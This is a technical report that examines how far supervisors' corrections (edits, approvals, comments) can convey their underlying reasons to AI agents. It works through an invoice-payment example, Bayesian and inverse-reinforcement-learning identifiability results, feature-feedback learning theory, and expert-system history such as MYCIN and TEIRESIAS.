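# Can human corrections transmit the reasons behind decisions to AI agents?

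## What a correction contains and what counts as conveying a reason

An AI agent is a computer program that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on its surroundings by writing files, sending messages, using websites or handing jobs to other programs. Its core is an AI model, now usually a large language model. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent makes plans and copes with uncertain outcomes under little or no human oversight. Users often set the goal in ordinary language, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developers supply the tools, such as a web browser and a memory.

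Most people who delegate work to an agent still check some of it and correct what they disagree with. Here, a correction is any response by a supervisor that marks, changes or comments on what an agent did. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that people edit an agent's work because they need the result themselves, so the edits provide teaching material that nobody has to pay for and that tends to be of reasonable quality.

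It is less clear what the agent learns from corrections. An expert who overrules an agent has a reason, a consideration that decided this case and would decide other cases too. The agent receives a changed output and sometimes a sentence of comment. The problem is older than language models. In *Talking Back*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues describe as a forerunner knowledge elicitation, the craft of getting an expert's knowledge into a form that other people or a machine can use.

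### One invoice, four reasons

Suppose a company lets an agent handle payments to suppliers. On the last day of the quarter, an invoice for $9,800 arrives from a supplier the company has never dealt with. It comes without a purchase order, the document that authorises a purchase in advance. Payments of $10,000 or more need a second signature. The agent proposes "pay". The supervisor changes this to "hold" and goes on to the next item.

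A competent supervisor could make this correction for any of several reasons. The amount may have looked wrong, since someone who wanted to avoid the second signature would ask for a little under $10,000. Perhaps the supplier is new and nobody has checked that it exists. Finance may want the cash to leave in the next quarter, or the company may require a purchase order before it pays. The agent would see the same one-word change in each case.

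These reasons lead to different decisions on later invoices. For each reason, the table shows how a supervisor who held only that reason would decide four such invoices.

| Next invoice | Just under the limit | New supplier | Quarter ending | No purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,900, supplier of ten years, mid-quarter, order attached | hold | pay | pay | pay |
| $400, new supplier, mid-quarter, order attached | pay | hold | pay | pay |
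| $3,000, supplier of ten years, last day of quarter, order attached | pay | pay | hold | pay |
| $3,000, supplier of ten years, mid-quarter, no order | pay | pay | pay | hold |

An agent that settles on the wrong reason for a hold will pay some invoices it should hold and hold others it should pay. The reason also determines what ends the hold. A missing purchase order may arrive by email, while a hold for the end of the quarter expires at midnight without anyone acting. A new supplier needs a background check, and a suspicious amount needs a second reviewer. An agent that has learned only to hold the invoice has no basis for choosing among these.

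If the missing purchase order was the real reason, "Hold invoices from new suppliers" is a surface rule, a pattern that matches the corrected outputs but isn't the expert's reason. It could match them for a long time, because new suppliers are the least likely to know that the company wants an order number.

### What each form of correction shows

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the feedback that agent interfaces should offer: thumbs up or down, edits to the output, a choice among options, standing instructions, and ratings with an optional written rationale. This report groups that feedback into five forms: approval or rejection, a choice between two outputs, a direct edit, a comment on what to change, and a comment on why.

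A bare rejection of "pay" shows that paying was wrong, but not whether the agent should have held the invoice, refused it or written to the supplier. Dix and colleagues describe the same gap in Query-by-Browsing, a database tool that infers a query from records the user marks as wanted or unwanted. The marks don't show why the user wanted a record. An approval can convey even less, because the user may not have looked at the action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study of a widely used coding agent in which experienced users moved towards approving actions automatically. The same users interrupted more often when something seemed unusual, so an interruption from them is probably stronger evidence than a long run of approvals.

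If the agent offers both "pay" and "hold", the supervisor's choice ranks the two. It shows nothing about a third option the agent didn't offer, and when the outputs are long, it doesn't show which of the many differences between them mattered.

A direct edit contains more, and Misra and colleagues extract three training signals from it: the edited text is an example to imitate, it is preferred to the original, and the amount of changed text measures how far off the agent was. They also warn that users may fix only some of the problems, so the edited version can still be poor. The amount of changed text is a better measure of error for writing assistants than for accounts departments. Replacing "pay" with "hold" is a smaller edit than tidying the greeting of an email, but it may determine whether $9,800 is paid. All three signals are also the same for all four reasons, because each reason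 produces the same edit.

Sometimes the agent does not have the deciding fact. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), an early attempt to infer the preference behind edits, included this difficulty in its experiments. A language model played the user and edited summaries and emails according to preferences that depended on the source of the document. The agent saw the document but not its source. The supervisor of the invoice agent may likewise have taken a phone call about this supplier last week, which would be a fifth reason, and one the agent could not find in the invoice.

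Comments help, but a comment saying what to change ("put this supplier on hold") can leave it unclear whether the change covers this invoice, this supplier until further notice, or all suppliers of this kind. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) note that feedback can concern a single action, a mistaken guess about the person's goal, a general preference or the limits of acceptable assistance, and they argue that systems should distinguish between these.

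A comment of this sort is easily mistaken for a reason. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) presents a review screen on which users can approve, edit or delete an agent's work or ask for a rewrite. When a user attaches an explicit reason to an edit, the system saves it to a memory file for later runs. In the paper's demonstration, the "reason" was a request for emoji and a lighter style in an email, and the agent wrote its next reply that way without a reminder. But this request is an instruction about what to write, and it doesn't explain why the reply should be light. If the user wanted a light style because the recipient was a friend, the same style would be a mistake in a letter to the bank.

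A comment that gives a reason, such as "no purchase order" written next to "hold", is the only one of the five forms that singles out one column of the table, but it is still partial. Dix and colleagues observe that people's explanations are often incomplete and typically apply only to similar cases. For example, a recruiter may justify one appointment by a doctorate and a strong publication record, and another by industrial experience and grant income. Likewise, the supervisor who writes "no purchase order" may pay the electricity bill every month without one. Dix and colleagues suggest drawing out the missing part by showing the person a nearly identical case that went the other way and asking what the difference is. This works only if the person can explain the difference. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may not be aware of their own preferences, and much expertise is tacit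 knowledge, which people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words.

In ordinary products, comments explaining why are also the easiest form of feedback to skip. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) makes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons the main way to give feedback and advises designers against forcing users to write anything. This is reasonable if the aim is to get many responses, but it means users' reasons often aren't collected.

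### How a correction reaches the model

Even when a supervisor writes down a reason, it can still fail to carry over to later tasks. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by when feedback takes effect. A message sent in the middle of a task can redirect that task without changing the model for the next one. Lasting change happens in one of three main ways.

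Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Call the invoice and its file *x*, the agent's output *y* ("pay") and the corrected output *y′* ("hold"). Fine-tuning on edits adjusts the model π to raise the average of log π(*y′* | *x*), the log-probability it assigns to the corrected output given the input. This expression does not include the reason for the correction. Developers can include it by adding the comment to the training example. Tayal and colleagues report that early studies dropped the comment and trained on the revised output alone, whereas later work kept it. However, a model trained on comments may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong.

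Developers can also train a reward model, a separate model that learns from people's preferences to score outputs, and then train the agent to produce outputs that score well. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, does without the separate scorer. It trains on the pair directly and widens the gap

log [π(*y′* | *x*) / π₀(*y′* | *x*)] − log [π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)],

where π₀ is the model before this training. In words, "hold" should gain probability relative to "pay", measured from where the model started. Either way the supervisor's judgment shrinks to a single number, which Tayal and colleagues describe as the maximal compression of verbal feedback. Nothing in that number identifies the feature of the invoice that earned it.

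Agent memory is text that the system keeps from earlier sessions and gives to the agent in later ones, without changing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, writes itself notes based on the user's corrections and preferences. These notes load at the start of every conversation as context, not as enforced rules. Memory is the one route that can preserve a reason in the supervisor's own words, but the quality of a note depends on what wrote it. After an edit with no comment, "hold invoices without a purchase order" and "hold invoices from this supplier" are equally fair records of what happened.

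The routes can also be combined with different forms of correction. For example, in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) let people send messages, edit the work, change the plan or revise the grading criteria, and adapted their agents by storing text in some cases and changing weights in others.

### Repeating, deciding and stating

"The agent learned the reason" can mean that it repeats the right output in a similar case. For example, it answers "hold" when shown another $9,800 invoice with no order, from a different new supplier, on the last day of another quarter. This is useful, but the agent would give the same answer if it had learned any one of the four reasons or had only memorized the first case.

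Conveying a reason can also mean that the agent decides correctly when the surface rule and the reason lead to different decisions. If the missing purchase order was the reason for the correction, the agent pays a new supplier that has an order and holds payment to an old one that does not. A divergence test uses cases of this kind.

Or it can mean that the agent can state the reason when someone asks.

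This report judges whether a correction has conveyed its reason mainly by whether the agent decides correctly when the surface rule and the reason disagree. A company delegates its invoices so that the supervisor need not see them all, and it depends on the agent's decisions about the unseen ones, some of which will not resemble anything the supervisor corrected. An agent's repetition of a corrected decision gives no assurance about those invoices. Its statement of the reason is not a reliable test either, because an agent can state the reason and still decide wrongly, or decide correctly without being able to state it.

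A model can make the correct choice for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied reward models that critique two answers before choosing the better one, and compared their critiques with those of human annotators. Between 20 and 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique. For two 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 26 and 34 per cent. In one example, the model prefers the right account of the French Revolution because of its structure, while the human annotator preferred it because the other account got the history wrong. The mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, because it is hard to reach the correct number at the end of a long calculation by bad reasoning, while a model choosing between two options can be right by luck. The researchers used another language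 model to judge whether the critiques matched and validated this method on only 49 examples, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have been sound objections that the annotator did not happen to raise. Even if many were, a correct choice would still be weak evidence of a correct reason.

An agent can also state a rule correctly and still not follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took corrections from real sessions with coding agents and tested six models on 19 later tasks in which the same preferences applied. Agents that used Mem0, a system for storing and retrieving memories, still failed 57.5 per cent of the applicable preference checks. Compliance was 31.6 per cent without any rules and rose to only 55 per cent when agents were given the full list. Some agents repeated the rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out. The preferences were mostly working habits,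 such as cleaning up files, so the study is better evidence of whether agents act on rules they can state than of whether they understand why the user cared.

It would be odd to require a stated reason, since many experts could not give one for their own decisions. Stating the reason is still useful, because a supervisor who reads "held because the supplier is new" can object before the next invoice arrives. Dix and colleagues count "right output, wrong reason" among the kinds of feedback a person might usefully give.

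The decision standard has a weakness too: passing rules out only the surface rules that somebody thought to test. An agent that gets every row of the table right might still be holding invoices because they arrive as scanned images, if all the ones without purchase orders arrived that way. Failure is easier to interpret. If an agent pays the old supplier's invoice without a purchase order, it was not deciding by whether there was a purchase order, whatever its notes contain.

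## What theory says about recovering reasons from corrections

An agent that sees "pay" changed to "hold" has to guess the supervisor's reason, and probability theory limits how good that guess can be. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a guess in the light of evidence. With *r* for a possible reason and *c* for the correction,

P(*r* | *c*) = P(*c* | *r*) P(*r*) / Σ P(*c* | *r′*) P(*r′*).

P(*r*) is the prior, the probability the agent gave to the reason before the correction. P(*c* | *r*) is the likelihood, the probability that a supervisor with that reason would make this correction. The sum includes every reason the agent considers, so the new probabilities add up to 1. If all the reasons make the correction equally likely, the correction doesn't change their probabilities.

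### The held invoice in numbers

Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.4 that the invoice was held because of its amount, 0.3 for the new supplier, 0.2 for the end of the quarter and 0.1 for the missing purchase order. All four reasons predict "hold" with certainty, so the likelihood is 1 in each case and the correction leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fifty more held invoices with the same four features wouldn't change them either.

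An approval can narrow down the possible reasons more than the correction did. Suppose the agent proposes to pay $400 to a new supplier in mid-quarter, with an order attached, and the supervisor approves. A supervisor who objected to new suppliers would have held the payment, so the probability of that reason drops to zero. The probabilities of the other three rise in proportion, to 0.4/0.7 = 0.57, 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 and 0.1/0.7 = 0.14.

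If the supervisor waves half of all invoices through unread, though, the approval only lowers "new supplier" from 0.30 to 0.18.

Suppose the probabilities are the original ones, but the supervisor adds the comment "no purchase order" to the correction. Suppose also that this supervisor names the true reason 80 per cent of the time and otherwise names one of the other three with equal probability, about 6.7 per cent each. The missing order then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the other reasons together have a weight of 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.06. The probability that the missing order was the reason rises from 0.10 to 0.57.

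| What the agent has seen | Just under the limit | New supplier | Quarter ending | No purchase order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hold alone | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The hold and the approval | 0.57 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| The hold and the comment | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.22 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.67 |

The comment moves the missing purchase order from the least likely reason to the most likely, but how much its probability rises depends on which errors the supervisor tends to make. "No purchase order" is easy to write, and nobody will argue with it. If this supervisor writes it half the time when the real reason is something else, the same comment raises the probability that the missing order was the real reason to only 0.15.

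A supervisor's reason may also combine features. For example, the supervisor may hold an invoice only if the supplier is new and the order is missing. Four features allow 15 such combinations, counting each feature on its own (2⁴ − 1), and the first correction fits all 15. The approval of the $400 invoice rules out only one. With 20 features, there would be more than a million combinations. Well-chosen cases can narrow these down quickly, though. If the supervisor approved an invoice that had every suspicious feature except a missing order, that would rule out seven of the 15. If the supervisor then held an invoice with nothing wrong except a missing order, only one combination would remain. But the agent has to encounter such cases, and the supervisor has to review them.

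This arithmetic also depends on the true reason being on the agent's list. If the supervisor held the invoice because of a phone call last week, which isn't on the list, the agent will divide its confidence among four wrong reasons, and more evidence about those four will not add the right one.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

In longer tasks the expert's reason is often a goal, and the agent sees a series of actions instead of a single verdict. Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn a high total reward, where a reward function assigns a number to each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) sets out the problem for a Markov decision process, a model in which the world is always in some state and each action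 leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. The paper assumes that the expert acts optimally. Two of its three algorithms also assume that the learner knows the expert's whole policy, meaning what the expert would do in every state. The third works from a finite set of observed runs.

Even under these generous assumptions, many reward functions fit. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a fit. If the reward depends only on the state, the expert's action *a\** is optimal in state *s* when, for every other action *a*,

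Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a\**) V(*s′*) ≥ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) V(*s′*),

where V(*s′*) is the total reward the expert can expect from state *s′* onwards. Now set the reward to zero everywhere. V is then zero too, both sides are equal, and any behaviour whatever passes the test. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, drew an awkward consequence. A method that always recognises a person who cares about nothing must misread some people who do care, because the indifferent person may happen to behave just as they do.

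Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This is efficient to compute, but it only breaks ties between reward functions that fit the behaviour. For the invoice, it would favour whichever reason made paying look worst, whether or not that reason was true. Recent methods still need such rules. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the learner penalises rewards that make never-observed actions look optimal. It then picks, from the remaining rewards, the one that best separates the demonstrators from a policy it assumes is much worse.

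More data of the same kind doesn't remove the ambiguity. In a numerical example from *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) gave their program the complete optimal policy and the exact workings of the environment, and it found a reward function that reproduced the behaviour closely but was not the true one. They also showed that the reward becomes identifiable, up to a constant, if the learner sees the same expert act under two different discount rates (how much less later rewards count than immediate ones) or in sufficiently different environments. By the same logic, an agent might learn more from watching the supervisor for a week at a company with different suppliers and rules than from watching for another year at the same company.

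### Telling goals from mistakes

Experts also make mistakes, and an agent that treats every decision as optimal will build those mistakes into the goal it infers. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) allows for random error by assuming that experts usually choose better actions over worse ones. It combines prior knowledge with the expert's actions to give a probability for each possible reward function. But people's errors often follow a pattern. A supervisor who always overestimates the risk of fraud at the end of a quarter will hold the same invoices as one who wants to keep the cash until the next quarter, so an agent can't tell their reasons apart from those decisions alone.

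*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) asks whether a learner could work out a person's goals and errors together. It describes a person as a pair: a reward function R and a planner *p*, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits if *p*(R) equals the observed policy. The first result is almost trivial: any reward function can be paired with some planner that produces the observed behaviour, so a learner cannot rule out any goal from behaviour alone.

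The usual reply to results of this kind is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and found that this preference leads to absurd answers. Three pairs are about as simple as any that fit:

- a person with no goals who acts by fixed habit,
- a person whose only goal at each moment is to do whatever they in fact do,
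- a person who hates everything they do and always picks the worst option.

A program that already produces the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to produce any of these accounts. A realistic account is longer because it has to record which biases the person has and how strong each one is. Simplicity also cannot distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner minimise it instead of maximising it leaves the behaviour identical and adds almost nothing to the length. A supervisor who wants fraud to succeed but makes the wrong decision every time is therefore about as simple an explanation as a careful one who wants to prevent it.

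The second pair in the list, in which the supervisor wants "hold" wherever the supervisor would say "hold", is the main concern in practice. That description is true, but an agent that can only reproduce the corrections has learned nothing more.

Armstrong and Mindermann assumed that the learner knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, so more observation would not help. Their result also depends on using a "reasonable" programming language, because in a contrived language the true pair could be the shortest. They argued, but did not prove, that realistic pairs are more complex, citing the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

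People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, which nobody could have learned from watching behaviour alone. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of these, so it is unlikely to infer that the supervisor favours fraud. But the four reasons for holding the invoice are all sensible, so the agent can't use common sense to choose between them. Even interpreting a comment requires such an assumption, that people usually write down their real reason, which the 80 per cent figure in the invoice example quantified.

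### What comparisons leave undetermined

Much of the feedback that trains language models consists of choices between two outputs. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what a learner can't determine about a reward function from several kinds of data, even with an infinite amount. For each kind, they identified the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged. If two reward functions produce the same data, the learner can't choose between them, but this does no harm if both would also lead to the same decisions later.

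One such change is potential shaping. Give every state *s* an arbitrary number Φ(*s*), and replace the reward for moving from *s* to *s′* by

R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount rate. Over a whole run the added terms cancel, apart from the starting value Φ(*s*₀), so every run from the same start goes up or down by the same amount. An agent might thus get credit for asking a supplier for a missing order and lose it again when the order arrives. Nothing in the expert's behaviour would show whether the expert cares about the asking or only about the order. For an agent that plans perfectly, this makes no difference.

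Another change does make a difference. Suppose a supervisor values paying a genuine supplier at +1 and paying a fraudster at −200, and one new supplier in a hundred is a fraudster. Paying a new supplier is then worth 0.99 − 2 = −1.01 on average, and holding the payment is worth 0, so the supervisor holds it. A second supervisor simply dislikes new suppliers and values paying them at −1.01, whether or not they are fraudsters. The two make the same decisions as long as the fraud rate stays at one in a hundred. If the company then starts vetting its suppliers and fraud disappears, the first supervisor would pay new suppliers, but the second would still hold their payments. An agent that learned from past decisions has no basis for choosing between the two.

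Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the data show only the average value of each action, the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment works differently from the old one. The result is this strong because they let the reward depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

Comparisons can do better if people compare outcomes instead of actions. Ranking "paid, and the supplier was genuine" against "paid, and it was a fraud" distinguishes the two supervisors. For comparisons between pieces of behaviour of any length, Skalse and colleagues found that the data determine the reward for every step that can occur, provided that people choose the worse option more often the closer the two are in value, at a rate given by a fixed formula. The error rate then shows how much better one option is than the other, whereas choices without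 errors show only which is better. Measuring that rate requires asking about each pair many times, so a supervisor who compares two drafts once does not provide enough data. The result also requires people to err exactly as the formula predicts, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that real demonstrators rarely fit such models.

They also found that most kinds of data are good enough if the agent plans optimally and stays in the environment where it learned. The exception is error-free comparisons, which don't show how large a gain would justify a given risk. An invoice agent whose suppliers never change might therefore do well for years without having the right reason.

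### Corrections that name a difference

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a teacher who corrects the learner's answer and also names a feature. In each round, the learner predicts a label for a new case and cites an earlier case with that label that it judges similar. The teacher stays silent if the prediction is correct. Otherwise, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that separates the new case from the cited one. In the paper's example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse, and the teacher answers that it is a fish because it lives in water. Some mammals also live in water, but the feature only has to separate the kind of fish the teacher has in mind from the kind of mammal that includes horses. Ripple-down rules, a way of building expert systems case by case, rely on a similar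 exchange.

Their algorithm is simple enough to run by hand on invoices. Suppose the supervisor paid the first invoice, which was an ordinary one, so "pay" is the default. Then an invoice arrives without a purchase order. The agent proposes to pay it, citing the first invoice. The supervisor says to hold it because it has no purchase order, and the agent writes its first rule, to hold invoices that have no order. Next comes the electricity bill, also without an order. The agent proposes to hold it, citing the previous invoice. The supervisor says to pay it because it falls under a regular contract, and the agent narrows the rule to invoices that have neither an order nor a regular contract. The supervisor's first explanation left out this exception, and the agent learned it after one mistake.

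Dasgupta and colleagues assumed that the teacher's cases fall into *m* groups, that all cases in a group have the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. They proved that the learner then makes at most *m*² mistakes, however long it runs. This is because each mistake either starts a new rule with one condition or adds a condition to an old rule. There is at most one rule per group, so there are at most *m* rules. Each added condition permanently excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than *m* conditions. If the teacher uses only *k* different features, the limit falls to *km*. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later showed that no algorithm can do better than the order of *m*² in the worst case.

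The limit on mistakes doesn't depend on the number of available features. With five groups it is 25, whether the invoices have 20 features or 20,000. With labels alone, every additional feature is one more possible explanation. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, constructed an extreme case in which each example has infinitely many yes-or-no features and just one of them decides the label. A learner that hears the explanation makes one mistake, because the teacher then names the deciding feature. With only labels, the learner can keep making mistakes forever if the examples are unhelpful enough, since infinitely many features still fit after any number of examples.

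Dasgupta and colleagues tried the algorithm on 101 animals, each described by 21 features and assigned to one of seven classes. In the run they report, it made 14 mistakes before it classified all the animals correctly. No person took part, and after each mistake the program picked a separating feature at random. A human teacher might choose better features, but might also name wrong ones.

A reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected in the published NIPS reviews that the method seems to leave the whole effort of building the model to the user. The objection is partly right, because the learner never discovers a feature for itself and depends on a teacher who can say what separates two cases, which people with tacit knowledge find difficult. But a difference between two particular cases is easier to name than a general rule, and the teacher only has to name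 one after a mistake. The teacher does have to see every mistake, because the learner treats silence as agreement and counts a wrong payment that nobody reviews as correct.

Teachers also contradict themselves. Dasgupta and Sabato allowed for up to *k* exceptions, cases like the platypus that don't fit the teacher's own groups. The original algorithm can handle exceptions by giving each one its own group, but they showed that the number of groups may then grow with the number of features, which removes the algorithm's advantage. Their new algorithm acts on a feature only after the teacher has given it more often than exceptions could explain, and it deletes rules that grow too long. With five groups, it makes at most 30 mistakes if there are no exceptions, and at most 104 if there are three exceptions and no two of them produce the same misleading feature.

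Bar Oz and colleagues found that bad explanations can cause many more mistakes than bad labels. If the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes with a perfect teacher, *k* faulty rounds can raise that limit to (*k* + 1)*d* + *k*, and for some problems no algorithm does much better. With labels alone, each faulty round adds only about one mistake. In their hardest problem, the learner has to combine *d* explanations before any of them is useful, and one false example can spoil the whole set. Bad explanations do far less harm in other problems, and why the problems differ is still an open question. Explanations can help a lot in this theory, but an agent shouldn't rewrite its rules after a single explanation.

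### Corrections as communication

The results on inverse reinforcement learning assume that the expert acts while the learner watches. A common reply is that a person who corrects an agent is usually trying to tell it something. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in a paper on communicative demonstrations, point out that pauses, repetitions and exaggerated movements can carry meaning when both sides understand that the demonstrator is trying to teach. For example, a cook who washes their hands slowly and in full view after handling raw chicken is showing the observer that contamination matters.

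Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this into a model with three steps. Someone who is simply doing a task chooses better actions with higher probability, which gives P_doing(*j* | R), the probability of a course of action *j* given the reward function R. An observer applies Bayes' rule to what they see:

P_observing(R | *j*) = P_doing(*j* | R) P(R) / Σ P_doing(*j* | R′) P(R′).

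A teacher anticipates this and prefers the courses of action from which the observer would draw the right conclusion:

P_showing(*j* | R) = P_observing(R | *j*)^α / Σ P_observing(R | *j′*)^α.

The exponent α measures how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstration. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as α grows the teacher settles on the clearest one. Ho and colleagues illustrate this with even numbers. Both 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are valid sets of examples, but only the second would teach the concept.

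In the first of two experiments, participants moved through a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the goal, while others had to show a partner where it was and earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. Often two routes were equally short, but one also led towards a different goal for most of the way. The analysis covered 59 people. On trials where the model predicted that the two groups would differ, participants who were showing took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, against 1.05 for those only doing the task. Those who were showing also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

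The second experiment, with 58 people in the analysis, comes closer to the problem of reasons because the partner had to apply the lesson to a different grid. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe for participants or lost them points, and participants knew which were which. Those who were only doing the task took the efficient route, so an observer could not tell whether they avoided a colour because it was dangerous or because it was out of the way. Those who were showing made detours over safe colours and went back and forth across them, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the others. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which treats the person as only doing the task. It recovered the true values of the tiles better from the paths of people who were showing. An agent can therefore benefit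 from good teaching even if it is not designed to recognise teaching.

Ho and colleagues left open how much more a learner could gain by assuming that the teacher chose the example on purpose. Applying their formula to the invoices gives an idea of the size of the gain. Suppose the supervisor can choose between two invoices, the original with all four suspicious features and the $400 one whose only oddity is a new supplier. The supervisor picks the original and tells the agent to hold it. An agent that thinks the choice was accidental learns nothing about the reason, but one that thinks the supervisor was trying to teach can reason that the $400 invoice would have been a much clearer lesson about new suppliers. With α = 1, a supervisor whose reason was the new supplier would pick the original only 23 per cent of the time (0.3/1.3). If the reason was any of the others, the original is the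 only invoice to hold, so the supervisor would always pick it. The probability of "new supplier" therefore falls from 0.30 to 0.09, even though the supervisor has added no comment and the agent has seen no other case.

If the assumption is false, this gain becomes an error. In ordinary work, the supervisor corrects whichever invoice comes next, mostly because the work has to be right, as Misra and colleagues noted about edits. An agent that took the original invoice for a deliberate lesson would then have dismissed "new supplier" without grounds, even though it might have been the true reason. The assumption is safer for an example that a supervisor writes into the agent's instructions, or for a comment nobody asked for. The supervisor didn't have to write either one, so the effort is some evidence that they meant to teach.

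## Case reports of expert systems built by interview and correction

An expert system is a program, typical of the 1970s and 1980s, that applies rules obtained from human experts. Builders of these systems could ask experts for their reasons, so the case reports show how much of the reasoning behind a decision gets into a program when someone tries to collect it.

A knowledge engineer usually began by interviewing an expert, then turned the answers into if-then rules, ran the program on test cases and showed the expert the results. If the expert objected, the engineer changed or added a rule and tried again. UT Austin's *Interaction with Expert*, a page of teaching notes, describes one such round. The patient was a 17-year-old girl with a persistent fever, headaches and heart symptoms. The program suggested the correct diagnosis, endocarditis (an infection of the heart's inner lining), but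 also suggested lung cancer. The physician agreed that lung cancer fitted the symptoms but said nobody would expect it in a patient this young. The builders then added rules to exclude certain cancers in young patients.

This correction is more informative than most because the physician named the deciding feature. The builders applied that feature to more than lung cancer, but they had to decide which cancers to exclude and what upper age limit to set for "young", since the physician didn't specify either.

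Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who did much to promote expert systems, called the slow part of this process the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. He meant that the labour of getting knowledge out of experts and into rules limited these programs more than their ability to reason did. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, attributes the bottleneck to experts who are unavailable, or who are unwilling or unable to explain what they know. Paying experts can buy more of their time, but it doesn't help those who can't put their knowledge into words. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the computer scientist Tom Gruber's website, calls the bottleneck the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous, since ordinary databases were far easier to build and maintain. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, still describe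 the problem as unsolved, and they use a language model to draft dictionary entries and concepts for their own system.

### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

Stanford researchers built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend antibiotics. Each rule gave its conclusion a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the evidence supported that conclusion. MYCIN worked backwards from the goal of identifying a bacterium, trying every rule that could identify one and asking the user for the facts those rules required. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) presented TEIRESIAS, a program that let a physician correct MYCIN without a programmer.

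In the session Davis printed, MYCIN had attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert objected to *Pseudomonas* and named two bacteria MYCIN had missed, *Klebsiella* and a kind of *Proteus*. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule that had produced *Pseudomonas*, which applied only if the bacterium's family was unknown. The expert judged the rule correct but said MYCIN should have identified the family as Enterobacteriaceae, which includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have identified this family and marked the condition on which each had failed. The expert approved both rules and agreed that neither should have applied here. A rule was therefore missing, and TEIRESIAS prompted the expert for one that would identify the family as Enterobacteriaceae for this patient.

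The expert typed a rule in English: if the infection is a primary infection of the blood and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of strength 0.8 that the category is Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS turned the rule into code by matching keywords, then translated the code back into English for the expert to approve. Its first attempt had four conditions instead of two, and the expert had to repair it.

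Next, TEIRESIAS compared the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing rules about category. Rules that mentioned the site and type of infection usually also mentioned where the bacteria had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offered to add such a condition. The expert accepted, and TEIRESIAS filled in "gastrointestinal tract" from this patient's record. The expert declined its suggestion that the rule name a specific bacterium. TEIRESIAS then checked that the conditions didn't contradict each other and that the rule would apply to this patient, and reran the case. All three errors were gone because, once the category was known, the *Pseudomonas* rule no longer applied and another rule identified the two missing bacteria.

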